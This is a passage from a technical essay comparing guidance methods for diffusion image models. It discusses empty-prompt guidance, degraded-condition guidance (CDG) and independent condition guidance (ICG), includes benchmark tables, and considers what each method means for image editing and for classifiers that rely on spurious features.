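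The method assumes that large changes under a fixed label are irrelevant to the class, which is not guaranteed. Xu and colleagues report that the method sometimes uses a poor noise level or removes the wrong number of directions, which leaves artefacts. It also requires a lot of computation. Because it changes the latent rather than the prediction difference, it does not directly give an editor a cleaner signal.

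If a classifier has learned to associate anglers with tench, its gradient favours adding a person to a photograph of a lake. A diffusion model trained on the same photographs would also tend to generate a person there, so a consensus filter would probably keep the angler, as it would the bars of the shark cage. The prediction difference in that part of the image may have nothing to do with the fish.

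This is the right outcome for an explanation, because the picture reveals that the classifier relies on anglers, but it would be a mistake for someone who only wanted to add a fish to the lake. Agreement with the prediction difference is evidence that a change is not adversarial, but it doesn't show that the change belongs to the class.

### Choosing what to subtract

Some accompanying content might cancel in the subtraction if both predictions included it. DiffEdit already applies this idea with its source prompts. Ordinary guidance instead subtracts the prediction for an empty prompt. Han, Zhang and Wang argue in *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (CVPR 2026) that the empty prompt is too far from the full one, so the difference mixes the requested content with style, structure and general denoising.

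Condition-Degradation Guidance (CDG) subtracts the prediction for a damaged version of the same prompt. A text encoder turns a prompt into a sequence of vectors, some for its words and others for padding or end markers. The padding has no meaning at first but picks up information about the whole prompt during encoding. By default, CDG replaces all the word vectors with those of an empty prompt and keeps the rest. It needs no training and adds almost no processing time.

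By the formula for comparing two prompts, the new difference approximates the gradient of

$$\log\frac{p(x_t\mid\text{full prompt})}{p(x_t\mid\text{damaged prompt})}$$

Anything that both prompts imply tends to cancel. Han and colleagues tested this by finding the main directions that the model's predictions share across many prompts. The ordinary difference overlapped substantially with these directions early in generation, while CDG's difference stayed nearly at right angles to them throughout, so CDG removes much of what different prompts have in common. The shared directions would not represent an angler who appears only with certain fish, so the test can't show whether he cancels.

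In *No Training, No Problem*, Sadat, Kansy and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite approach with independent condition guidance (ICG). They subtract the prediction for a condition unrelated to the picture, such as a random class label or random numbers. They reason that such a condition carries no information about the image, so the conditional prediction should reduce to the unconditional one. A model would then not need training with empty prompts.

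The reasoning has a gap, which the paper partly acknowledges. During training, the network always receives labels that match their pictures. So if it has learned the task perfectly and receives a noisy picture of a tench with the label "bicycle", it should predict the noise as if the picture showed a bicycle. That prediction matches the unconditional one only at very high noise, where the label and the noisy picture are almost independent.

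In the earlier example with two classes on a line, the gradient of $\log p(+1\mid x)$ at $x=+3$ is only 0.01. If ICG picks one of the two labels at random, its version of this gradient is 0 half the time and 1.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average, so it does not shrink once the class is present. With 1,000 classes, the random label is nearly always wrong.

Even so, ICG works well for generating images. Sadat and colleagues report an FID of 20.05 on Stable Diffusion, compared with 20.13 for ordinary guidance, and 5.50 compared with 5.56 on a class-conditional ImageNet model. Random numbers and random labels worked about equally well. Training without the unconditional task also reached the same quality about 30% faster.

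Han and colleagues compared all three choices on the same captions. The VQA score in the table is a question-answering model's confidence that the picture shows what the prompt describes.

| Model | Condition subtracted | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | VQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Empty | 35.69 | 31.73 | 91.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Unrelated (ICG) | 39.09 | 31.41 | 90.89 |
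| Stable Diffusion 3 | Damaged (CDG) | 34.05 | 32.00 | 92.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Empty | 34.56 | 31.85 | 91.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Unrelated (ICG) | 35.41 | 31.70 | 91.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Damaged (CDG) | 33.07 | 31.96 | 92.61 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Empty | 38.55 | 31.20 | 90.31 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Unrelated (ICG) | 37.44 | 31.15 | 90.21 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Damaged (CDG) | 37.11 | 31.21 | 90.62 |

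CDG scored best in every column, though by small margins. Its gains were larger on prompts that depend on fine distinctions. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it raised the score from 75.10 to 78.74 for telling similar things apart and from 73.70 to 76.06 for comparisons. The gains were smallest on the guidance-distilled FLUX.1-dev.

These tests evaluate whole generated pictures and don't show which difference would make the best edit mask or filter. Ordinary guidance and ICG can give almost the same FID while subtracting quite different predictions, so image quality is weak evidence about the signal at any one position.

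CDG may also cancel too much. When Han and colleagues generated pictures from damaged versions of "A cat is sleeping on a couch", the sleeping and the couch disappeared as words were removed, but the cat disappeared only once they also started removing the padding. At the default setting, then, the damaged prompt still implies a cat, and subtracting its prediction weakens the signal for an editor who wants to add one.

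CDG also offers no obvious way to remove the angler from the predictions of a model that takes class labels, since a label has no separate words to damage. Subtracting the prediction for another fish that anglers often hold up in photos might cancel the person, but it would also cancel much of what the two fish share, such as fins and scales. The remaining difference could help turn one fish into the other, but it would work poorly for adding a tench to an image of an empty lake.
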